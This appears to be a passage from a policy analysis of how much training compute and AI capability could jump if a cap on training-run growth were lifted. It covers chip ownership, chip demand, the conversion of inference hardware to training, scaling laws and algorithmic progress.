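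Utilization, the fraction of their top speed that a company's chips reach, cancels out of the ratio if it is the same before and after the cap. But inference chips might be harder to use efficiently in one huge run. If utilization fell from 40 to 30 percent, a ratio of 4.6 would drop to about 3.5. A longer run would raise the ratio.

A company could also exceed the ratio by using a larger share of its chips for training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research. A company that had used 8 percent of its chips for its largest run could in principle use all of them after repeal, which would multiply the ratio by about 12. In practice the limit depends on how much revenue the company would give up and how soon the chips could be ready for training.

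### Who owns the chips and who uses them

No single company owns most of the world's AI chips. Google, the largest owner, had around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together own more than 70 percent of the total. Meta alone owns roughly 10 percent. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad.

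The companies that train the best-known models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, and Google rents out much of what it owns. The next table shows Epoch AI's estimates of how much chip capacity five developers used for all purposes in December 2025. The last column divides the middle estimate by the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running.

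| Developer | H100-equivalents used, millions | 90% interval | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 0.55–0.7 | 4% |

A company's overhang ratio depends on how fast its own chip stock grows, and the leading companies' stocks have been growing faster than the world's. OpenAI went from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, quadrupling each year. If that continued for three years while a cap limited training-compute growth to 1.5 times a year, OpenAI's overhang ratio would be 19.

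Companies could not keep outgrowing the world's chip stock for very long. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. They would have 40 percent after about two and a half years and 80 percent after five. From then on they could grow little faster than the world stock. A company's ratio can therefore grow faster than the world's for several years, but only while its share of the world's chips can still rise.

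Google could also enlarge its largest run without buying more chips. It had about 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, two and a half times what DeepMind used. The rest served cloud customers or products such as advertising and search, and taking them back would mean breaking contracts or giving up profitable business. Companies that rent chips, by contrast, risk losing them because the owner may want them for itself.

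Much smaller shares of the chip stock matter if the danger is evasion. Five percent of 20 million H100-equivalents is a million, enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month if one Chinese project could gather them. The world ratio is of little use in such a case because the risk depends on how many chips one project can assemble.

### Whether a cap would weaken demand for chips

All these figures extend current purchases into the future, but developers might buy fewer chips if the law limited the models they could train. In 2023 some supporters of a pause saw that year's chip shortage as a sign that the effect would be large. Chip makers had been slow to expand even in a boom, so they would presumably be slower still if their biggest customers cut their orders. Critics replied that physical limits restricted how fast anyone could build factories, that Nvidia had little competition and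 could profit from scarcity, and that demand for inference from existing models would keep growing even if no one trained new ones.

Chip makers have been cautious about investing. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the surge in AI spending. They were cautious because, after the pandemic, customers had ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting them, and manufacturers had expanded to meet demand that did not exist. Repeated cycles of this kind reduced the number of significant memory producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three main ones.

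A cap on training runs, however, would remove only a small part of the chip orders. If all five developers in the table kept a run the size of Grok 4's going at all times, those runs would together use less than 5 percent of the chips operating at the end of 2025. The true share is higher, because today's largest runs are probably bigger and some experiments exist only to prepare for them. Even so, the cap would leave most of the demand in place, including all the inference and a great deal of research.

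The more serious version of the argument is that a cap would slow the growth of demand from future customers. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If customers only wanted more of the same answers, existing chips would soon be enough. Demand for chips has outgrown these savings partly because each new generation of models could do things the last one could not. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when coding and other long tasks were attracting customers. A cap that slowed such improvements in models would probably slow demand growth too, but there is no good estimate of how much.

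There was a large backlog, though, at least until recently. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive said that demand for its advanced chips was roughly three times what it could make. Some of those orders may again have been duplicates. But CNAS also reports that Anthropic limited use at peak hours, that Meta planned to keep older data centers longer because it could not get enough new servers, and that H100s, which went on sale in 2022, cost more to rent than they had several years earlier. With a backlog like that, if one company canceled an order for training chips, the next buyer would get them sooner.

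Rents continued to rise through most of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published that autumn. Since January, rents had risen 160 percent for Nvidia's H200, 120 percent for the newer B200 and 35 percent for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 rented for more. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and has an interest in showing strong demand, but the prices came from Ornn, a firm that tracks them.

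### What happened after the calls to slow down

The calls to slow down in September 2026 were a small test of the demand argument, since the heads of several large chip buyers publicly supported them. The fund manager who predicted at the time that spending would not really change has so far been more or less right. Musk, who had backed Amodei's call, announced that SpaceX would borrow $40 billion to buy chips and expand its data centers. AI stocks fell sharply that autumn, but reports attributed the fall to heavy spending and the debts of smaller cloud companies. But a voluntary call is a much weaker signal than a law, and chip orders take longer than a few weeks to change.

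Then, in November, prices seemed to start falling. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus that cast doubt on the belief that demand was insatiable. The Taiwanese site NOWnews relayed the article's main figures in *AI算力市場變天？*. One executive said rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40 percent within weeks. Another had just signed leases at up to 20 percent below October's average. At an event for trading computing contracts, 59 percent of attendees wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy, and some AI companies were trying to transfer capacity they had already agreed to rent.

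These reports concern unsold servers and resold contracts, not customers returning chips in large numbers. Individual executives reported the steepest price declines, in a market where most contracts are private. Ornn's hourly rental price for a B200 fell by a smaller 8.8 percent between 8 and 24 November, and prices had begun to recover slightly by the end of the month. After a rise of 120 percent since January, a drop of that size would leave the rent at about twice its level at the start of the year. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that chip rents rose that month. It is a weak source, but the disagreement is a reason not to conclude much from a few weeks of prices.

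Rents could also fall because supply is growing. Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes with Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. In that case, the stock is growing as fast as the overhang argument assumes. Low rents would reduce orders only later, after buyers had lost money on the chips they already owned.

### How weak would demand have to be?

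The overhang can shrink without any fall in chip sales. Suppose a growth cap of 1.5 times a year had started at the end of 2025, when the stock was 20 million H100-equivalents and the previous year's sales were about 13 million. Epoch AI finds the computing power a dollar buys has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023. If companies spent the same amount on chips every year, they would buy 1.49 times as much computing power each year as the year before. The table ignores retired chips.

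| Chip purchases after 2025 | Ratio after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold grows 2.5 times a year | 1.8 | 5.1 | 14 |
| Spending stays constant | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Computing power sold stays constant | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If spending on chips stopped rising, the ratio would level off below 2. And if companies bought the same amount of computing power each year, the permitted run would overtake the stock within three years. So a large overhang requires spending to keep rising, by about 68 percent a year in the first row. The largest buyers' capital spending has grown at a similar rate, about 70 percent a year.

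A cap would do little to reduce chip supply in the short run. New chip factories take two to four years to build, so output over the next few years depends mostly on decisions manufacturers have already made. The same delay keeps them from raising output quickly. AI companies used to get more chips by outbidding phone and computer makers for existing factory space, but AI now accounts for most demand for the main type of computer memory, so there is less space left to take from other buyers. The head of the memory maker SK Hynix has said that the chip shortage could last until 2030.

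The money available also limits how fast the chip stock can grow. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. If it grew 68 percent a year, it would reach nearly $5 trillion after three years and more than $13 trillion after five. Even $5 trillion would be an enormous strain, so a ratio of around 5 after three years is near the top of what seems likely for the world stock under a cap of this kind. A ratio of 13 or more after five years is hard to imagine unless AI had already made the world much richer, which the cap itself might delay.

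## How quickly inference chips could be put to training

The overhang ratio counts every chip in the stock as equally useful for training. Most AI chips installed so far can both train and run models, but a company that bought chips to serve customers may have installed them with too little bandwidth between them for a large training run, or spread them over too many sites. In future it may also buy chips that are barely usable for training.

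### What training needs that serving does not

A company that serves a model splits its chips into many small groups. Each group holds a complete copy of the model and handles its own requests, so the groups barely need to communicate, and if one fails the others keep running.

In a training run, all the chips work on the same model. Each group of chips processes a different batch of data and calculates gradients, which show how the model's parameters should change. The groups then average their gradients, update the model and begin the next step together, so one slow link or broken chip can hold up the whole run. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google's announcement of its newest AI chips, that at frontier scale each percentage point of lost time can mean days of lost training. Google aims for the training version to do useful work more than 97 percent of the time. When one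 of these chips fails, the network brings in a spare and the run resumes from its last saved state (ServeTheHome, 2026).

Links between chips get much slower with distance. Google's new inference chip can exchange 19.2 terabits of data a second within its pod, a tightly linked group of chips. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that the wider network for the training chip carries up to 47 petabits a second among 134,000 chips. That is about 350 gigabits a second for each chip, roughly a fiftieth of the inference chip's speed within its pod. Engineers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic within pods.

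*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the reporting rule for large clusters in President Biden's 2023 order applied only to those that exceeded both 10^20 operations a second and 100 gigabits a second of networking. A data center full of loosely connected inference chips could have been exempt.

Training also takes more memory. To run a model, a chip needs the parameters and some working memory for each task. To train one, it also needs the gradients and the optimizer states, which are running averages of past gradients used to help decide how far to move each parameter. In a common setup, the parameters, gradients and optimizer states together take about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with one byte or less for serving. A model with a trillion parameters would need 16 terabytes for training and about 1 terabyte for each copy that serves customers, not counting working memory.

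### Reinforcement learning needs both

Reinforcement learning narrows the difference between inference and training. Copies of the model attempt many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training chips adjust the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Copies of the updated model then begin another round.

Making the attempts is ordinary inference, so the chips that do it don't have to store gradients or work in step with one another. They only need regular copies of the updated model. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would take about 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, so these chips could be at another site.

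There seems to be no published measurement of how much compute a frontier developer spends on making attempts, but a rough calculation suggests that the share is large. Generating a token takes about 2 calculations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the developer trains once on every token, generation accounts for a quarter of the calculations. It accounts for much more of the chips' time, because a chip that is generating text spends a lot of that time waiting for data from memory. Suppose chips reach 5 percent of their top speed when generating and 40 percent when training (both figures are assumptions):

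generation's share of chip time = (2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 ÷ 0.05 + 6 ÷ 0.4) = 40 ÷ 55, or about 73 percent

If the developer trained on only one attempt in four and threw the rest away, the share would rise to about 91 percent.

If inference makes up 73 percent of the work in reinforcement learning, a company can use about 2.7 inference chips for every training chip. It could therefore use many of its inference chips for reinforcement learning without converting them, but beyond that ratio it would need more training chips as well. Unconverted inference chips would not help with pre-training. If a growth cap counted only pre-training, companies could already use their inference chips for reinforcement learning while the cap was in force, so repeal would make little difference to their reinforcement learning.

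### Which chips can train a large model

Nvidia's main GPUs and most of Google's TPUs are general-purpose AI chips. Nvidia expects its current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, to deliver four times the training performance of the previous generation and ten times the inference performance per watt, according to The Decoder's *With Groq 3 LPX, Nvidia adds dedicated inference hardware to its platform* (2026). Google sells Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, for large-scale training as well as inference. Quartz (2026) reports that a single chip did both jobs in every TPU generation until 2026. This is true of most TPUs now in use, though the first TPU could only run finished models. Moving a general-purpose chip from serving to training causes no loss from the chip itself, although the network around it may cause some.

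In April 2026 Google announced separate chips for training and inference. The TPU 8t is for large-scale pre-training, and the TPU 8i is for serving customers and the later stages of training. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the 8i as optimized for both inference and reinforcement learning.

Nvidia's version of the split is more drastic. It licensed the technology of Groq, a company that designed chips for very fast inference, and hired the team behind them. The resulting Groq 3 chip keeps its data in a small, extremely fast on-chip memory. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called its architecture "designed just for inference" in a keynote for NVIDIA (2026).

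The table compares the three chips. The last row divides the 16 terabytes needed to train a trillion-parameter model by each chip's fast memory.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | Groq 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Pre-training | Serving, reinforcement learning | Serving |
| Fast memory per chip | 216 GB | 288 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Speed of that memory | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s | 150 TB/s |
| Chips in one pod or rack | 9,600 | 1,152 | 256 |
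| Chips needed to hold the training data for the model's parameters | 75 | 56 | 32,000 |

The 8i looks quite capable of training. Vahdat says both chips can run various workloads, and the 8i has more memory than the 8t and 80 percent of its peak speed. Google doesn't appear to have published how much slower the 8i is in a large training run. Its lower peak speed suggests it would be at least 20 percent slower, and its smaller pods would probably slow it further, because more traffic would have to leave the pod.

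The layout of the links matters too. The 8t uses a grid in which each chip communicates mainly with its neighbors, which suits training dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token). In a group of 1,024 chips, data may need up to 16 steps to cross such a grid but at most 7 to cross the 8i's network. Gupta and Mugazambi say the shorter routes help with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the model, often on different chips. Training these models involves moving tokens in the same way, so the 8i's layout might be less of a handicap for training them than for training dense models.

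Groq 3 is much less suited to training. It would take 125 full racks just to hold the parameters, gradients and optimizer states of a trillion-parameter model in fast memory. Each rack also has 12 terabytes of ordinary memory, according to Nvidia, so two racks would have enough room, but the chips would then lose the speed that people buy them for. Even for inference, Nvidia pairs them with its GPUs, which process the customer's text and store the context of the conversation, while the Groq chips do part of the computation for each new token. Nvidia gives no figure for training on them, and it seems safest to assume that they add nothing to pre-training. They could still help generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

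Some chips that rely on on-chip memory can still train models. Cerebras sells systems that do this by keeping the parameters in separate memory and streaming them through the chip.

### What companies are buying

Neither Google nor Nvidia appears to publish how its sales divide between training and inference. In mid-November 2026 Google Cloud listed all its eighth-generation TPUs as "coming soon", so cloud customers presumably had few of them, though Google may have been using them itself. Nvidia announced full production of the Groq racks in August, and Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* named SpaceXAI and the cloud companies Nebius and CoreWeave as the first customers.

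General-purpose chips are selling on a far larger scale. In its first quarter of production shipments, Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-center revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia had also planned Rubin CPX, an inference version of its GPU, but ServeTheHome reports that the company has more or less dropped it in favor of the Groq racks.

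Huang advised customers to use only Vera Rubin if most of their work is high-volume inference. He said customers who do a lot of coding and other highly priced work might add Groq chips to about 25 percent of a data center. Even in that portion, the Groq chips would work alongside GPUs, so they would make up less than a quarter of the hardware. This advice is a sales pitch rather than data on actual orders, but it suggests that inference-only chips will remain a minority of Nvidia's sales for now.

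Today's mix of chips would matter little after a few years under a cap. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, chips installed before the cap would make up about 6 percent of it after three years. A growth cap might push buyers towards inference chips even without a rule like the one in the hardwired pause, because they would have less use for extra training capacity. But general-purpose chips are easier to repurpose, and a company that expected the cap to end would have good reason to keep buying them.

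### Large sites and links between sites

A large training run is easiest to do at a single site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading site in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and a power demand of about 300 megawatts. Companies have built larger sites since. According to Epoch AI, the developer Crusoe aimed to expand a campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts in 2026.

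One campus of that size might be enough for the jump after a three-year cap. If training compute started at Grok 4's level, grew 1.5-fold a year for three years and then jumped 4.6-fold, as in the earlier estimate, the resulting run would need about 2.3 million H100-equivalents for 100 days. At Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that would take 3.4 gigawatts. But Pilz and colleagues also found that the leading systems' computing power per watt improved 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, a site with new chips could do the same work with about 1.1 gigawatts by the end of 2028.

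But a company buying chips to serve its customers has little reason to put so many in one place. Several medium-sized sites serve customers just as well, and it is easier to find enough power for them.

Companies can train a model across several sites, though they reveal little about how well it works. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, in more than one data center. Gupta and Mugazambi say that Google's software can now combine more than a million TPUs from several clusters into one training system, though this describes a capability rather than a completed run. Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to push more companies towards training at several sites, in which case they would build the necessary links anyway. Letting each site train separately for a while before combining the results reduces the traffic between sites, but the model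 may then learn less from the same amount of compute.

### Taking the chips away from customers

A company that wants to use its own inference chips for training must stop using them for inference. Suppose renting an H100-equivalent costs $2 an hour. At that price, using a million of them for 100 days would cost $4.8 billion, and the company would lose more than that if it normally charged customers well above the cost of the chips. A frontier company could accept that loss if it expected to gain a decisive lead. It would hesitate to do so for a modest improvement, especially if its customers might move to a competitor and stay there.

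Contracts constrain some companies more than others. A cloud company that has promised chips to customers has to wait for the contracts to end, buy back the capacity or breach the contracts. A developer that rents chips for its own service can usually choose what to run on them. It could start by slowing its free service or by using chips that are idle at night. Those idle chips could generate reinforcement-learning attempts, but they'd be of little use for a synchronized training run, which can't easily give up half its chips every morning.

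Engineers then have to prepare the network, which may mean adding switches and cables between racks, testing them and replacing faulty parts that did no harm while each group of chips worked alone. There seems to be no public record of anyone converting a large inference site to training, but construction times suggest some limits on how long it would take. Tom's Hardware reports that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month. According to Epoch AI, xAI completed Colossus in 122 days, while a large data center typically takes one to two years. A site that already has power, cooling and chips should take less time to rewire than a new one takes to build, so a few weeks to a few months is a reasonable guess if the parts are available. Laying new fiber between distant sites could take much longer.

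Developers also have to prepare the training run by choosing the data and model design, testing settings in smaller runs, and fixing software faults that appear only when very many chips work together. Much of this can happen before the inference chips are free. Under a growth cap, developers would also have experienced teams and working software from their permitted runs. A run several times larger than the last permitted one would still bring some new faults, though developers were used to increases of that size before the cap.

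### A worked discount

The overhang ratio can be adjusted for chips that are unsuitable or slow:

usable increase = overhang ratio × share of chips suitable for training × relative efficiency

Suppose, for illustration, that the ratio is 10, 40 percent of the chips are suitable for a large run, and those chips are 70 percent as efficient as a purpose-built training cluster. The usable increase is then 10 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 2.8. The next table applies the same formula to other assumptions and to the ratio of 4.6 from the earlier three-year estimate.

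| Suitable share | Relative efficiency | Left of a 10-fold overhang | Left of a 4.6-fold overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| 70% | 80% | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 70% | 2.8 | 1.3 |

The first row is probably closest to today's stock, which is mostly general-purpose chips. The last row would fit a future in which companies had bought mostly inference hardware and spread it across many sites.

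The formula probably discounts the overhang too much, because it applies the penalty to all the chips, including those that already train the largest permitted model and are clearly suited to training. If the penalty applies only to the additional chips, a tenfold overhang shrinks to 1 + 9 × 0.28, or about 3.5-fold.

A company could also choose which chips to use. If its largest run normally takes only about 8 percent of its chips and 40 percent are suitable for training, it has five times as many suitable chips as the run needs. It could serve its customers on the inference chips and train on the general-purpose ones, which would make the increase 7-fold at 70 percent efficiency. Inference-only chips can therefore enlarge the jump indirectly, by taking over work that would otherwise occupy chips better suited to training.

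## How much capability a sudden increase in training compute would buy

A company that frees enough suitable chips can do a much larger training run. But each equal step in capability requires multiplying the compute again, so five times as much compute does not make a model five times as capable. Compute is also only one of several things that make models better.

### Catching up or resuming

In his 2023 post for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman described two simplified models of what happens when a leading developer stops making bigger training runs and later starts again. In the catch-up model, progress follows an underlying curve, and the developer returns to that curve once the restriction ends. In the resume model, progress continues at its old rate from the point where it stopped, so a two-year pause leaves the developer permanently two years behind. He thought the truth was somewhere between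 the two models but did not know where.

Suppose a growth cap had set developers back by a year. Under the catch-up model, they would make up that year soon after repeal, which is the jump people worry about. Under the resume model, they would stay a year behind. Staying behind would be safer if the cap had applied to everyone, but a company that had held back alone would never regain its lead.

To distinguish between the two models, Stein-Perlman asked how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if trained in 2018, five years earlier. If compute largely determines capability, the 2018 model would have been nearly as good, and developers can catch up by adding chips. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year (a fairly low estimate), the 2018 model would have been only about as good as a 2023 model trained with 1/240 of GPT-4's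 compute. Extra chips are therefore a poor substitute for five years of research. But a growth cap doesn't stop research, so developers would mainly miss what they would have learned from larger training runs.

Stein-Perlman expected that loss to matter, because a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. Better models also attract the revenue, investment and skilled staff needed to build the next ones. Under a growth cap, companies would gain less of this experience and fewer of these resources than without one, but more than during a pause.

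### What a scaling law predicts

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and their average prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Researchers describe this with a scaling law:

error = irreducible part + constant × C^(−a)

Here C is training compute, and the irreducible part is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the exponent a as 0.154 in the 2022 study behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Since 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70, ten times the compute cuts the reducible part of the error by 30 percent. If the total error were 2.3, of which 1.9 was irreducible, a tenfold run would lower the total by only 5 percent, to about 2.18.

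That exponent is now mainly of historical interest. A 2024 study found exponents of 0.092 to 0.106, and Gundlach and colleagues found 0.093 in their own small experiments. With these exponents, a tenfold increase in compute removes only 19 to 22 percent of the reducible error. Some of the difference may come from the texts the researchers used and how they split them into tokens, so the newer values do not prove the old one wrong.

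A lower prediction error does not translate directly into new abilities. Much of the error comes from details, such as exact word choice, that matter little for solving a math problem. Scores on any one test also tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero while an improving model is still far too weak for the test, then rise quickly over a fairly narrow range. The same drop in error can therefore leave one score unchanged and double another.

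Two studies measure capability more directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best score has risen by about 0.55 a year. To isolate the effect of compute, the paper compares models of different sizes within three Meta model families, each trained by a single method. On average, the score rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 (0.168 × 2.30), or about eight months of progress at 0.55 a year.

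*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the time horizon, a measure developed by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. With algorithms held fixed, the horizon grew roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute made it about 2.8 times as long.

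The table applies these results to several increases in training compute. The 4.6-fold increase is the earlier estimate for a three-year cap, and the 2.6-fold increase is what might remain if some chips proved unsuitable.

| Increase in training compute | Cut in reducible error, 2022 exponent | Cut in reducible error, exponent of 0.1 | Ordinary progress in the capability score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
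| 2.6-fold | 14% | 9% | 4 months | 1.5 times as long |
| 4.6-fold | 21% | 14% | 6 months | 2.0 times |
| 10-fold | 30% | 21% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| 100-fold | 51% | 37% | 17 months | 8.1 times |

These figures come from a few families of fairly old models. Across the three that Ho and colleagues used, the slope ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, so a run with ten times the compute might be worth 6 to 10 months. Whitfill and colleagues also saw the gains level off somewhat for the largest models. One reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the bigger models had too little data for their size. Some of the leveling off remained after an adjustment for this, so the table's estimates for larger increases may be too high.

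The score also gives an estimate of how much lost progress developers could recover. After three years under a cap that limits compute growth to 1.5 times a year, uncapped runs on the old trend would be 37 times as large as capped ones, a difference worth about 13 months of progress. A 4.6-fold jump in compute would recover nearly six of those months if algorithms had improved equally fast with and without the cap. This estimate is close to halfway between the two models.

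### Better models from smaller runs

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was close to a direct test of a large increase in compute, because it used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* drew a trend from Meta's Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 was on or above it. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 higher than GPT-4, more than the 0.39 expected from the extra compute alone. Even so, the news site Transformer reported that many people found the model disappointing. OpenAI's o1, which had extra training in reasoning, already scored higher.

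GPT-5 followed six months later and scored 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5, about as much as the best score usually rises in a year. But its final training run probably used less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for later stages. New methods of training models to reason then improved the later stages enough that a developer could match the old performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, since its spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

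The two and a half years after GPT-4 are the nearest thing to a trial of a growth cap. Epoch AI found that most of the best models from this period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, which implies growth of at most 1.55-fold a year. Progress did not slow, and Ho and colleagues found signs that it sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 a year, although their method often detects accelerations that are not real. A cap of 1.5-fold growth a year might therefore slow progress less than the scaling figures suggest. But reasoning training produced an unusually large gain while initially using little compute, and nobody can count on another such gain during a cap.

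xAI relied more heavily on compute for Grok 4, which tied with OpenAI's o3 on the capability score. About a month later GPT-5 did at least as well with around a fifth of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had more or less tried to get its result by brute force. A company that rushed to use its spare chips after repeal might get a similarly modest return.

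Much less is known about the models of 2026. In late 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI expected no new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027, but an estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong discussion, puts two 2026 models, Mythos and Spud, at about that size. The estimate assumes that a company used 300 megawatts of chips for three months. It counts 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as the 16-bit operations counted in most older figures. If the estimate is roughly right, training runs have grown quickly again, but no public data seem to separate the effect of their size on capability from the effect of better data and methods.

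### What else a sudden run would need

A larger training run needs more data, and good new text is scarce. The Chinchilla study recommended increasing model size and training text in equal proportion, so a run with 4.6 times as much compute needs about 2.1 times as much text, and a run with ten times as much compute needs about 3.2 times as much. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum projection, predicts that a 2031 model with 11 times the pre-training compute of a 2028 model will bring a smaller improvement than the previous step, partly because the data shortfall grows from 4-fold to 15-fold.

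More careful selection of training text has helped a great deal so far. In a small-scale experiment published in September 2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data had cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs had cut it only 3.7-fold. However, most of the datasets were selected from the same web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can gain by filtering a fixed stock of text. Developers also train on text written by AI models, but the experiment did not test how well that works.

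Reinforcement learning needs training environments, which are collections of tasks with a way to grade the attempts. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could not have scaled up GPT-5's post-training much further before release, because it lacked either the data or enough compute and time to run the necessary experiments. A growth cap would give companies years to prepare. If the cap also counted reinforcement learning as training, they might build more environments than they could use, and this second stockpile would make the jump in capability after repeal larger.

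Companies could also run many of the necessary small experiments in advance, although these take a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

Calendar time is harder to save up than hardware. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*. After the cap is repealed, a company could use more compute in its first run by training for longer, but that would delay the model. Reinforcement learning and testing come after pre-training, so the extra capability would take at least several months to appear.

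### Better algorithms under the cap

Algorithms would keep improving while the cap limited the size of training runs. Analysts combine the two into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

Nobody knows this rate of improvement well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's estimate of 2 to 6 times a year. The table shows more recent estimates, and most include gains from better data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their estimate from small experiments on methods introduced between 2012 and 2023.

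| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | None given | 9 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 1.9 to 37 | 43 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 216 times |
| Epoch AI, the author's best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 1,000 times |

The faster algorithms improve, the less a cap on training compute slows the growth of effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about 10-fold a year, which is the product of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for more spending and 3 for better algorithms. Capping the growth of training compute at 1.5-fold a year would reduce the product from 11.25 to 4.5, which slows growth by about 38 percent on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improved 10-fold a year rather than 3-fold, the cap would slow growth by only 25 percent.

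The jump would still be 4.6-fold after three years, because permitted runs would already use the better algorithms, but it would start from a higher level. At Ho and colleagues' rate, the last permitted run would have about 730 times the effective compute of the last run before the cap, and repeal would raise this to about 3,400 times. The extra six months of progress would come when models are already much stronger, which may be when surprises are most dangerous.

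The cap might also slow the algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress depends on the compute used for experiments, and the time horizon grows as follows:

growth of horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + 0.95 × growth of experimental compute)

The growth rates are natural logarithms of the yearly factors, and the 0.95 comes from an estimate for OpenAI. If experimental compute grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with the chip stock, while training runs grew 1.5-fold, the horizon would lengthen about 1.8-fold a year. If training runs also grew 2.5-fold, it would lengthen 2.3-fold. So most of the progress would continue under a cap that didn't limit experimental compute.

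Companies might look harder for efficient methods if they could not do larger training runs. Stein-Perlman doubted this because he saw no reason why they would have neglected such methods before. A commenter replied that researchers who expect twice the compute next year look for different improvements from those who expect no increase, and that some of the neglected methods might also work well at larger scale. There is little evidence either way.

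Some methods help more as runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. If researchers found a method like this while a cap was in place, the scaling figures would underestimate the gain from a larger run. But such methods are rare, and their advantage can be hard to see in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

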